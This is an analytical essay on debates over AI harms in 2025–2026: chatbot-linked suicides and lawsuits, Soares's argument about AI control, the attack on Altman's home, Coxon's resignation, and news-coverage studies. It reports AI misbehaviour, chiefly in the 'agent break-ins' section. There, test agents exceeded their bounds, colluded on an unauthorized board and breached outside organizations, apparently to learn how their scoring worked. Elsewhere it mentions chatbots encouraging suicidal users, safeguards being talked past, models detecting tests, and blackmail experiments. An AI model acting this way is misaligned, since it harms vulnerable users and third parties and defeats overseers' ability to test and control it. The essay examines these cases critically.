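Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that even a person's conversations with a chatbot can't establish whether it caused their suicide, because so little is known about why people kill themselves. Igor Galynker, a psychiatrist who directs a suicide prevention laboratory, lost three patients to suicide in nearly 40 years, and none had told him that they meant to harm themselves. One research review found that about half of the people who died by suicide had denied any suicidal intent in the previous week or month. Since specialists can't reliably predict suicide in their own patients, the article doubts that a lawyer or a pundit can know that a death would not have happened without a chatbot. It concedes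 that a chatbot could harm someone already in crisis by validating their hopelessness.

This is a good reason to distrust the claim "ChatGPT killed him", but a weaker reason to clear the product of blame. Doctors often can't predict which patient will have a heart attack, but they know a fair amount about what raises the risk. A chatbot that discourages a suicidal boy from confiding in his family could also raise the risk of suicide without being the only or main cause. A Techdirt reader commented that we may never know whether an AI caused a suicide, but we can find out whether the company took reasonable steps to prevent one.

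The uncertainty also applies to everyone else's claims. In its answer, OpenAI attributes the harm to Adam's misuse of the product, which is also a causal claim. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* cites people who say that a chatbot saved their lives, including 30 users of the app Replika, but acknowledges that such evidence is anecdotal. A user can't be certain that he would have died without Replika, just as a widow can't know that her husband would have lived without Eliza. The user does know how he felt, and both kinds of testimony have some value, but it is inconsistent to treat his account as data and hers only as grief.

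Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* objects on historical grounds and predicts a technopanic, a moral panic in which public alarm about a technology grows out of proportion to the evidence of harm. Parents sued Ozzy Osbourne in 1985 over a song, the makers of the online game EverQuest in 2002, and Netflix in 2021 over the series *13 Reasons Why*, each time after a suicide. Such suits generally failed, partly because the law protects expression and partly because the families could not show that the song, game or series had caused the death. The article calls on researchers to decide in advance what evidence would show that chatbots harm young people, and then to run proper studies.

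Freethink's most useful contribution is a close reading of Sewell's messages. News reports often quote a line in which the bot seems to tell him that fear of pain is no reason to hold back. But the same reply continues, "You can't do that! Don't even consider that!" Those words are hard to reconcile with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's statement that the character never de-escalated the situation. In a later exchange, the bot asked Sewell to "come home", which his mother's side reads as encouragement to die. Freethink considers it more likely that the bot was continuing a fantasy in which home was a fictional kingdom.

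The chatbot may well have been unable to tell a frightened child from a character in a story, but that does little to excuse the company, because it makes the chatbot unsuitable for such a child to confide in. Freethink partly accepts this. It grants that the chatbot failed to warn anyone that a teenager was contemplating suicide, and that a lawyer might argue this was negligent. It also cautions that alerts for every dramatic role-play would waste emergency workers' time.

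The comparison with songs has a further weakness. A reader of Marcus's post asked what Eliza had done to Pierre that Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* had not done to the readers who supposedly imitated its hero in the 1770s. Marcus had already given part of the answer by citing the number of people using chatbots and the intimacy they develop with them. A chatbot also responds to what one person has just typed, whereas Goethe's novel gave every reader the same words. OpenAI's systems had also been identifying Adam's messages as self-harm content, which is information that record labels do not have about their listeners.

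The families began the campaign themselves, which also complicates the charge of panic. KEYT reports that Garcia raised the alarm about chatbots for teenagers when she filed her suit. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026, are suing OpenAI and want children kept off ChatGPT until independent testers have verified its safety. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) quotes his mother's complaint that ChatGPT "had twenty-three days to warn a mother, but it never did." Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, estimates that about 250 people have contacted her organization about harms they attribute to chatbots. Her estimate doesn't measure how common the harm is, since satisfied users have no reason to contact a lawyer, but it does mean that outsiders with a theory to promote didn't invent the issue.

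Journalists also have a duty to report these deaths. A death that leads to a lawsuit over a product with hundreds of millions of users is news, and if careful writers ignore it, careless ones will still cover it. Marcus wrote his post partly because people were arguing about Pierre without knowing the facts. Techdirt notes that reporters have guidance on covering suicide, meant to reduce stigma and the risk of imitation, and complains that coverage of chatbots often reduces a death to a single explanation. That is a fair complaint about how reporters cover these deaths, but it doesn't show that they should stop covering them.

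### Soares's argument from Raine's death

Nate Soares used Adam's death to warn of a much larger danger in the Guardian in September 2025, calling the case "the seed of a problem that would grow catastrophic" if AI systems became smarter. He said ChatGPT's creators had neither wanted nor intended it to drive teenagers to suicide. Health Tech World's *Chatbot-linked deaths highlight existential AI risks, says expert* (2025) repeats his remarks. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, and he was days away from publishing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

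Put in order, with the unstated parts filled in, his reasoning runs as follows:

1. ChatGPT behaved toward Adam Raine in a way that drove him to suicide.
2. OpenAI neither wanted nor intended that behavior.
3. Developers therefore can't keep the systems they train exactly on target.
4. The smarter a system is, the more it matters that it is slightly off target.
5. Companies are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans at every task, and a miss there would be catastrophic.

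Soares states as fact that ChatGPT drove Adam to suicide, which the Raines are still trying to prove. The death makes people listen to his argument, but the argument doesn't depend on ChatGPT having caused it. If ChatGPT wrote messages that OpenAI had trained it not to write, those messages are evidence that OpenAI's control over its model is imperfect, and they would be equally strong evidence if Adam had survived.

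The Raines' lawyers seem to disagree with Soares about whether OpenAI intended the chatbot's behavior. They write that the death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", and they mean commercial ones. Lawyers in the related cases say these choices include a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, a tendency to flatter and agree, and a habit of keeping the conversation going. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the family's allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. That allegation is particularly awkward for Soares. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says the trial will be about whether OpenAI rushed a dangerous version to market to win the AI race.

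The family's theory is that OpenAI wanted a chatbot people would keep talking to, and built one. This does not mean that OpenAI wanted anyone to die. On the family's theory, the company had enough control over its product but neglected to use it. A chatbot can be made to end a conversation after the hundredth alarming message without a breakthrough in AI control research.

Soares could answer that this only moves the problem. A company that trains a model to please its users, and finds that it also pleases them when they are in despair, has, like King Midas, been harmed by getting what it asked for. That is a reasonable explanation of the flattery, which OpenAI came to regard as a fault, since it said that its next model, GPT-5, had made progress in reducing it. But it does not address the decision to let the conversation run. Soares's explanation better accounts for why ChatGPT produced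 such messages, and the family's for why nobody stopped them. Internal documents could show how much OpenAI knew and what it was willing to accept, and a trial is the most likely way for them to become public.

**Whether the case shows a lack of control.** Techdirt notes that Adam reportedly got round several of ChatGPT's protections. OpenAI regards that as misuse, but it partly supports Soares, since safeguards that a 16-year-old can talk his way past don't amount to firm control. It also makes the case less like the catastrophe Soares fears, because Adam was directing the chatbot at least some of the time. In a scenario in Soares's book, an AI called Sable spreads across the internet, manipulates people and wipes out humanity as a by-product of its own projects. Nothing in the public record of Adam's conversations suggests that ChatGPT had a project of its own. Controlled experiments are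 more relevant evidence than Adam's death for the claim that AI could act on its own projects. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism mentions experiments in which the researcher Aengus Lynch showed AI models resorting to blackmail.

A single case also can't show how often control fails. OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 gave "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies 25% less often than before. The journalist Decca Muldowney and the linguist Emily Bender asked how often such responses had occurred before. That rate was undisclosed, so the remaining problem could be small or enormous.

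Newer, more capable systems seem to have improved on the behavior that Soares cites. Techdirt refers to a survey in which many mainstream chatbots had become notably better at recognizing suicidal intent and directing people to help. OpenAI makes the same claim about its newer models in City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, though it faces several lawsuits and has an interest in saying so. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT in February 2026, a correction that came far too late for Adam but that the model didn't resist.

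This is real evidence against a simple version of Soares's claim, that smarter systems misbehave more often. His actual claim is about how much a mistake matters, and it could still hold if mistakes became rarer. Suppose that each new generation of AI goes wrong half as often as the last but does three times as much damage when it does (both numbers are invented). Expected harm then rises by half with every generation, even as the chatbots get visibly better behaved. If the damage only doubled, expected harm would stay level. Whether expected harm rises therefore depends on both rates, and we can't estimate either from Adam's case.

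The three deaths don't correlate with how capable the chatbots were. Pierre was talking to GPT-J, which was much smaller than GPT-3, the model behind many of OpenAI's products at the time. People become attached even to very simple software. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary became so absorbed in his original ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned users' statements back into questions, that she asked him to leave the room. A chatbot may need to be fluent to do this kind of harm, but it doesn't need to be anywhere near superintelligent, so the problem would remain even if AI progress stopped tomorrow.

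Soares and Yudkowsky have other arguments for expecting a catastrophe, and these may be good, but a reader persuaded by Adam's death alone has not considered them.

### A death as proof of power

In August 2025, within days of the Raines' lawsuit, Stephen Marche cited Pierre's death in arguing that AI deserves more respect. He was reviewing *The AI Con* for the New York Times. The book, by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, attacks companies' inflated claims about AI and discusses Pierre as one of the technology's first casualties. Muldowney and Bender (2025), in *Are We Supposed to Celebrate Lethal Technology?*, quote Marche as calling the book's skepticism "a welcome corrective" but adding that overblown hype doesn't mean AI products "aren't occasionally miracles." He wrote of Pierre's death that "no merely mechanical object has ever talked somebody into suicide before," and he saw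 in this "an extraordinary new power".

Muldowney and Bender replied, "bro, is that a good thing??" Bender also complained on social media that the newspaper had criticized the book's authors for not seeing people's deaths as a reason to be impressed with a technology. Hanna wrote that by this standard student loans are an incredible innovation.

In the quoted lines, Marche was claiming that the technology is powerful. Something can be both powerful and terrible, so asking whether it is a good thing slightly misses his point. Hanna's joke is the better answer. Plenty of ordinary things push people toward despair, so a death tells us little about how remarkable the thing involved was. Marche also says that the chatbot "talked" Pierre into suicide, which is more than Marcus was prepared to say after reading the last conversation. And if GPT-J and the old ELIZA could both captivate people, that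 power may come largely from human loneliness.

Marche comes closer than anyone else in these disputes to criti-hype in Vinsel's sense, because he made a harm sound like an endorsement of the technology, though he seems to have been more awed than alarmed. Soares instead presented ChatGPT as a product that doesn't do what its makers want, which is little help in selling it.

Muldowney and Bender conclude from Adam's death that OpenAI is "fully responsible" for its product and should answer for all the harm it does. Like the Raines' lawyers, they treat the chatbot as a set of design choices. They also repeat one of the lawsuit's most serious allegations as though it were established, which shows that critics of hype can also claim more than the evidence supports.

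### Were Marcus and Soares exploiting the deaths?

Marcus's 2023 post does well on relevance, accuracy, consent and remedy. He argued that chatbots would give vulnerable people incompetent advice and that more deaths might follow, and Pierre's last conversation is an example of such advice. Marcus corrected the headlines, admitted that causation was unclear and listed the things he didn't claim. He named three larger worries (misinformation, cybercrime and lost jobs) but never suggested that Pierre's death was evidence for them. The widow had publicly blamed the chatbot before he wrote, although that isn't the same as agreeing to have her husband's last messages posted in English. Marcus favored measures that fitted the case. He wanted to keep chatbots away from vulnerable patients until the chatbots were competent, and perhaps away from unsupervised children.

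He argues more loosely in his later post. He moves from a list of deaths, including Adam's and Sewell's, and a separate essay on what AI is doing to institutions, to his growing conviction that generative AI is on balance "not a step forward for humanity". The deaths provide little support for that view, because a judgment on balance must also count the benefits.

Soares does worse, though not in every respect. The case is relevant to his claim about control, and he admitted that it was not yet the catastrophe when he called it a seed. But he was inaccurate about the cause of death, and the remarks Health Tech World quotes do not mention the design choices the family blames. The Raines had made their son's story public, but they did so to hold a company accountable for its product, and their lawyers' explanation of what went wrong partly contradicts his. He made the remarks just before his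 book came out, which will make people suspicious, though his institute had been issuing the same warning for years.

Soares is most open to criticism over his proposed remedy, a global ban on advances toward superintelligence, which he compares to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Such a ban would have left GPT-4o on the market. Garcia and the Habibs asked for safer chatbots and limits on children's access, and California's legislators responded to Sewell's case with a law on companion chatbots. Soares's argument would have been sounder, and much harder to call exploitation, if he had cited the messages as evidence that ChatGPT doesn't reliably do what OpenAI trains it to do, and let the family speak about the death.

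## The disputes of 2026: an attack, agent break-ins and a resignation

Like AI safety advocates, some of their critics draw large conclusions from a single event. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, and some critics blamed warnings of human extinction. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that during tests, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into other organizations' systems. In September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew over 150 million views on X in about two days.

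### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April, a man attacked the home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman with a bottle that briefly set a gate on fire. Nobody was injured. Less than an hour later, authorities say, the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempted murder and attempted arson. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty in May and also faces federal charges. His public defender called the case a property crime at best, according to El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026). The acting federal prosecutor promised to treat it as domestic terrorism, according to Infobae's *El sospechoso del ataque en la casa de Sam Altman* (2026).

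Most of the evidence about his motive comes from the authorities. According to court filings, he wrote that AI was a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". Prosecutors say he carried the names and addresses of AI executives and stated that someone who urges others to kill should lead by example. Before the attack, he also told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. Fear of extinction therefore very likely explains whom he chose to attack.

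Many people share his fear and harm nobody, so it doesn't explain why he attacked anyone. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that a judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August and that his attorney says he was suffering from acute psychosis. His parents say his mental health had recently begun to fail. If the attorney is right, public talk of extinction may have shaped the content of his delusion without causing his illness.

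In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Jordyn Abrams (2026) makes the fullest case against apocalyptic language about AI. She argues that people who believe the end is near will tolerate more risk, and that some will commit extreme acts to prevent it or bring it on. Her examples are the Islamic State, white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and the Zizians, a cult-like group that has been linked to six deaths and whose leader came to see AI as a threat. She concludes that AI leaders should be open about the risks but avoid "doomerism".

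The mechanism is plausible, but all her examples are groups or people who turned violent. Measuring how much apocalyptic belief raises the risk of violence also requires counting the believers who stayed peaceful. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be roughly 100 million adults, almost none of whom have attacked anyone.

Her advice is also hard to follow, because someone who honestly puts the chance of extinction at 10% can't say so in soothing words. The attack doesn't affect whether he is right. If he is exaggerating, he should stop for that reason alone, and if he isn't, the attack hasn't changed the danger.

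Abrams mostly quotes technology executives, including Altman himself, who once told senators that AI could "go quite wrong". Other commentators criticised campaigners. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, was the obvious target because Moreno-Gama had joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI said that none contained an explicit call to violence and that one was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). Stop AI, a separate group that had taken direct action against OpenAI the year before, also came under scrutiny. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

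PauseAI (2026) said that a handful of commentators had opportunistically "seized on this incident" to make the whole movement look extremist. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and its risks, condemned political violence without exception and added that nothing hurts a cause more. The public defender accused prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness to win a billionaire's favor. PauseAI and the defense both accused others of exploitation, a charge more often made against AI safety advocates.

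Judged by the standards for citing a death linked to a chatbot, critics who cited the attack did reasonably well on consent, because Altman himself asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He also suggested, however, that a hostile profile in The New Yorker had played a part, and wrote that fear of AI was justified. The critics did worse on accuracy, because Abrams states that the suspect's mindset led him to attack when the suspect's illness is one of the main things in dispute.

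The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a more careful speaker, who thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community but accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as permission for extreme acts. The speaker wanted continuing work to prevent radicalization. That is sensible advice for groups like PauseAI, which says it moderates its forums, though a moderator could have done very little about one ambiguous message in two years.

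### Break-ins by agents under test

The best-documented break-in was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out between 11 and 13 July, as it acknowledged in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack.

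METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

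On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organizations during tests it had configured wrongly, as Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

Coxon called such events "warning shots". He said OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems "entirely of their own accord", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blames OpenAI instead, in Philip Ball's article *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). By her account, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally prevent hacking, its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and the operators could have shut the model down at any time if they had been paying attention.

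Given Mitchell's account, "entirely of their own accord" seems exaggerated, because OpenAI had set the agents to work on hacking and disabled the usual restraints. But poor containment explains only how the agents could reach Hugging Face, not why hundreds of them attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. METR's explanation, that they were looking for information about the scoring, fits the King Midas problem, an early step in the usual argument for existential risk.

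The incidents give much less support to the later steps in that argument. According to Mitchell's account, the agents had no power to prevent a shutdown, and nothing in it suggests that they tried. Companies that test capable agents carelessly would probably see some break-ins like these even if future systems turn out to be easy to control. The incidents should therefore raise a listener's estimate of the chance of extinction only a little.

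Mitchell's remark about paying attention matters, however, because an off switch is useful only to someone who knows there is a reason to press it, and OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it had ended. Poor containment is also close to Coxon's complaint. He told Axios that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing their systems. Calling the July attack a mere security failure answers the claim that AI is already escaping human control, but strengthens the claim that its makers are careless. That carelessness is a large part of the danger if future systems will be far more capable.

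Critics such as Paris Marx suspect that stories about "rogue" agents are good publicity. OpenAI can't have planned this story as publicity, because the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew who was responsible. Critics have a stronger case against the words used to describe the attack afterwards. Ball complains that reporters made the model sound like a serial killer by saying it had "gone rogue", and that an independent report commissioned by OpenAI described agents running "workstreams" and recruiting one another. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich noticed that this vocabulary leaves out the corporations, although they designed the test and were supposed to supervise it.

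The break-ins most directly support stricter rules for secure testing and timely disclosure. Such rules could have prevented or shortened the attack, and Mitchell and Coxon could both favor them without agreeing about extinction.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself, and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly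 on track" to find one.

Reports disagree about Coxon's age and how long he worked at Anthropic. Most, including *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), give his age as 27. Jones gives it as 28, but he was writing a month later, and Coxon may have had a birthday in between. *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) relays a claim that he had worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. The best available figure is four months, which Coxon gave himself, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). The three years of research he mentioned in his post include his time at OpenAI, which he joined in 2023.

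Both men were talking about future systems. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. Hubinger also called the risk from present models low, according to NDTV. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. Many people who shared the 10% figure left out this qualification, which made the warning sound like a claim about chatbots already on sale.

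Coxon had less inside evidence than the reaction suggested. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. His basic fear about AI didn't come from his job either. According to the Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he had read *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, while at school. Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower" and says he only repeated in public what researchers say in private.

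Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers play down the danger for the press, "to sound sensible", but admit in private to being afraid. This conflicts with the idea that companies exaggerate the danger to impress investors. He is one person reporting other people's conversations, though Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, supported him on the record. Their testimony is decent evidence of what people at the companies believe.

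### Whether a model can have goals

Richard Seymour's September essay in Jacobin attacks the theory behind the extinction warning. He argues that a large language model is a fixed mathematical function that runs whenever someone uses it, and has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may talk as if it had goals, because this helps them predict its output in situations they have tested. But the goal is only their name for a regular pattern in that output, so it can't cause anything. In Seymour's view, the extinction story depends on mistaking this pattern for a real cause that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on or gathering resources.

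He is right that a description that works in tests may fail elsewhere, and the argument for existential risk extends it to systems nobody has built. His comparison with a thermostat is less convincing. A thermostat has no inner life, but it will keep heating a room while the house burns down. Safety depends on whether a system keeps acting toward a result when circumstances change, and whether it finds new ways to get there. The agents in July had a test to do, and hundreds of them also tried to find out how the scoring worked. The break-in at Hugging Face would have happened whether or not people call that a goal.

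Seymour is also describing a model rather than an agent. The model may be a fixed function, but an agent runs it repeatedly and can read earlier notes, whether its own or those of other agents. This gives the agent some of the persistence over time that Seymour says a model lacks. That persistence doesn't imply that the agent would develop the long-term, hidden ambitions in Bostrom's scenario, and Seymour's skepticism about them is reasonable.

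Seymour also argues that fear of AI can attract as much investment when it is sincere as when it is cynical. He doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger "really believe all they say in good faith". He asks why people keep building something they think has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and answers that "the risk is the justification". If conscientious people don't build it with suitable constraints, the reasoning goes, worse people will build it without them.

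This is a much better objection than an accusation of lying, and it fits Anthropic well. But Coxon made nearly the same criticism when he resigned, writing that people at Anthropic believe "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called joining that race a "hubristic gamble", and he quit because he no longer accepted the justification Seymour describes.

Seymour also calls Hubinger's post "officially sanctioned, even approved", whereas Stanciuc describes the estimate as unprompted. If Anthropic did approve the post, it let a senior employee say the company had no plan for its biggest problem, which is an odd thing to tell investors. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from people like Hubinger more shocking than the resignation, and his title shows how badly people could take the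 message.

### Whether the press defers to insiders

Ball accepts that both men are sincere too. He objects mainly to how reporters treated them. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he told viewers to consider the OpenAI break-in. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether Coxon had anything more to offer, since anyone who followed the news could have said the same. He also complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger arrived at his number.

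Prospect gives a similar example from the BBC's Newsnight. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, said Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

Some reporters were critical. Within two days of the resignation, Fortune (2026) ran a headline saying that Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question. Stanciuc pointed out that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate. So deference wasn't universal, but a few articles can't show how common it was.

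An answer to Ball's question about the number would help, because an estimate like Hubinger's has to combine several judgments. Hubinger's post gave only the total, so the figures here are invented. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 50% chance that it has dangerous aims if it arrives, and a 40% chance that it then kills everyone. Multiplying these gives 10%. If the three chances were 30%, 30% and 20%, the result would be under 2%. At 70%, 70% and 60%, it would be about 29%. Moderate disagreement at each step can change the total more than tenfold, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell which judgment to question.

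Ball considers people in the industry less reliable commentators than outsiders. He has a point about the forecast itself, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make anyone an expert on how a civilization might end. But employees do know things that outsiders don't, such as how closely their company supervises its tests. Coxon told Axios, for example, that it had become "just a daily fact" of the work that models recognize when they are being tested. If so, a model's good behavior in a safety test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. A reporter could have learned much more by asking him about that than by asking when the apocalypse would come.

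### Who profits from the warning

Tenbarge calls apocalyptic announcements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation, "based on literally nothing". She also describes the anxiety they cause, which economic arguments tend to miss. When she reposted a skeptical thread about Coxon, many anxious readers wrote to her. People who repeat a frightening number without explaining it do some harm even if they mean well.

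Profit looks like a weak explanation for Coxon's behavior. Anthropic employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Coxon left two months short of that and said he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds shares in OpenAI, so he could benefit if talk of extinction raised the value of AI companies. But he also suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which would probably hurt the value of those shares. He may have gained in other ways, since he is now famous.

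The suspicion has somewhat more support when applied to the people who spread his message. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Nonprofit researchers quickly amplified his message, and some of their groups' funders have ties to effective altruism, according to Hindustan Times. AI boosters call this a coordinated plot to bring in regulations that favor the biggest companies. But advice and reposts are normal in any campaign, and they don't show that anyone wrote his views for him.

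Jensen Huang's reaction is also hard to explain if fear sells AI. He runs Nvidia, which supplies the chips for much of the AI boom, and few people have more to gain from exaggerated ideas of what AI can do. He said he admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. AI executives evidently disagree about whether such warnings are good for business.

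Plenty of people who don't work for AI companies have given the same warning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Bostrom's book came out before ChatGPT existed. They are hard to dismiss as salesmen, but Coxon had read Bostrom at school, so Coxon's warning isn't independent of theirs.

### The missing evidence

Jones's complaint, that Coxon and Hubinger offered no evidence, is the simplest of the four and the hardest for them to answer. Coxon gave little detail about how extinction would happen, and Jones says there is no evidence for recursive self-improvement, the process Hubinger fears. He also lists failed predictions, including Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years and Musk's forecast of a person on Mars within ten years.

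The list of failed predictions supports his point less than he wants it to. Most of the examples are optimistic promises about products, and one man's wrong prediction about Mars gives us no reason to doubt another man's warning about AI. The failures do give us reason to ask any forecaster for an argument.

He goes too far in saying there is no evidence of self-improvement. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Reuters, September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*). People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders have reason to treat the figure with caution. It is still evidence that AI is taking over part of the work of building AI. It doesn't show that the process will speed up without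 limit or that people will lose control of it, and Hubinger's estimate depends on both.

Jones is also less dismissive than his opening suggests. He later writes that "the existential threat is very real, even if not dystopian or apocalyptic", and gives the examples of rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking critical infrastructure. He thinks constant exaggeration makes it harder for the public to take those risks seriously. His position is closer to Coxon's than the phrase "cry wolf" implies, because an AI that attacks infrastructure by itself has already escaped somebody's control. They disagree about how much damage AI could do, and neither has published a step-by-step estimate that would let a reader decide who is right.

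## What counts of news coverage, public interest and funding show

If warnings of extinction take attention from present harms, there should be fewer articles about discrimination, fewer grants to study it and fewer bills to prevent it than there would have been without them. Researchers have counted some of these. Extinction was not the main AI danger in the news up to late 2024, and groups working on present harms kept getting money after the warnings of 2023. It is much harder to tell whether they would have got more without those warnings.

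### Which harms the news reports

The most detailed count, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, covers January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers searched a database of online news from six countries for 40 keywords about AI. They collected the full text of 31,252 articles, about a sixth of those they wanted, because many of the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick out the articles that described a harm and summarize each one, which produced 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles. The model also sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists. As a check, the researchers sorted 300 harms by hand, and their labels mostly matched the model's.

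The table covers four of the seven kinds of harm and gives the percentage of these articles in each country that mentioned each one. A row can add up to more than 100% because an article may mention several.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
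| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |

Extinction has no category of its own and mostly falls under the one for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, along with more ordinary problems such as unreliable software. That category as a whole appeared in 21.4% of the Israeli articles and 20.0% of the American ones, and less often everywhere else. Some mentions of extinction may have been counted in other categories, for instance in articles about terrorists using AI to make a bioweapon. But extinction is unlikely to have come up in more than about a fifth of the articles, and the true share is probably much lower. A broader analysis of news from 27 countries gave existential risk its own category, which ranked fifth out of six, ahead of only environmental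 risk.

These figures count against the idea that coverage of extinction pushed everything else out of the news. But they don't measure prominence, because a magazine cover story and a short item on a local business page each count as one article. Allaham and colleagues also pooled almost three years of news, so a few weeks of heavy extinction coverage in 2023 would barely affect the totals.

The American figures also vary with the outlet's political leaning, which Allaham and colleagues took from ratings by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. When right-biased outlets wrote about the safety of AI systems, they concentrated on dangerous capabilities that might cause mass harm or extinction. Left-biased outlets wrote more about weaknesses in existing products, such as ChatGPT's easily broken guardrails.

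Right-biased outlets also mentioned discrimination more often than left-biased ones, in 36.1% of their articles against 24.9%, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives. Left-biased outlets gave examples such as mortgage algorithms that turn down applicants of color. So a high count for "discrimination" doesn't mean the press was covering the harm that most critics of extinction warnings have in mind. The right-biased group is small, at roughly 460 articles.

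### News reports of psychiatric harm

Harms from the way people use AI, such as relying on it too much, got the least news coverage in all six countries. The count ended in October 2024, the month Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, and coverage of chatbots and mental health has grown a lot since then.

In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon reviewed 71 news articles in English and French that linked a specific psychiatric crisis to a chatbot. The articles described only 36 separate cases, so ten such reports may be about only five people.

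Two of the researchers coded every article for the evidence it gave and what it said about causes. Of the 61 articles with a recorded type of evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, eight on relatives and seven on lawsuits. Only one relied on police or medical documents. This doesn't mean that the deaths are in doubt. A chat log is good evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but it doesn't show what else was happening in the person's life. Only four of the 71 articles mentioned another possible explanation for the crisis, and 38 gave no information about the person's psychiatric history.

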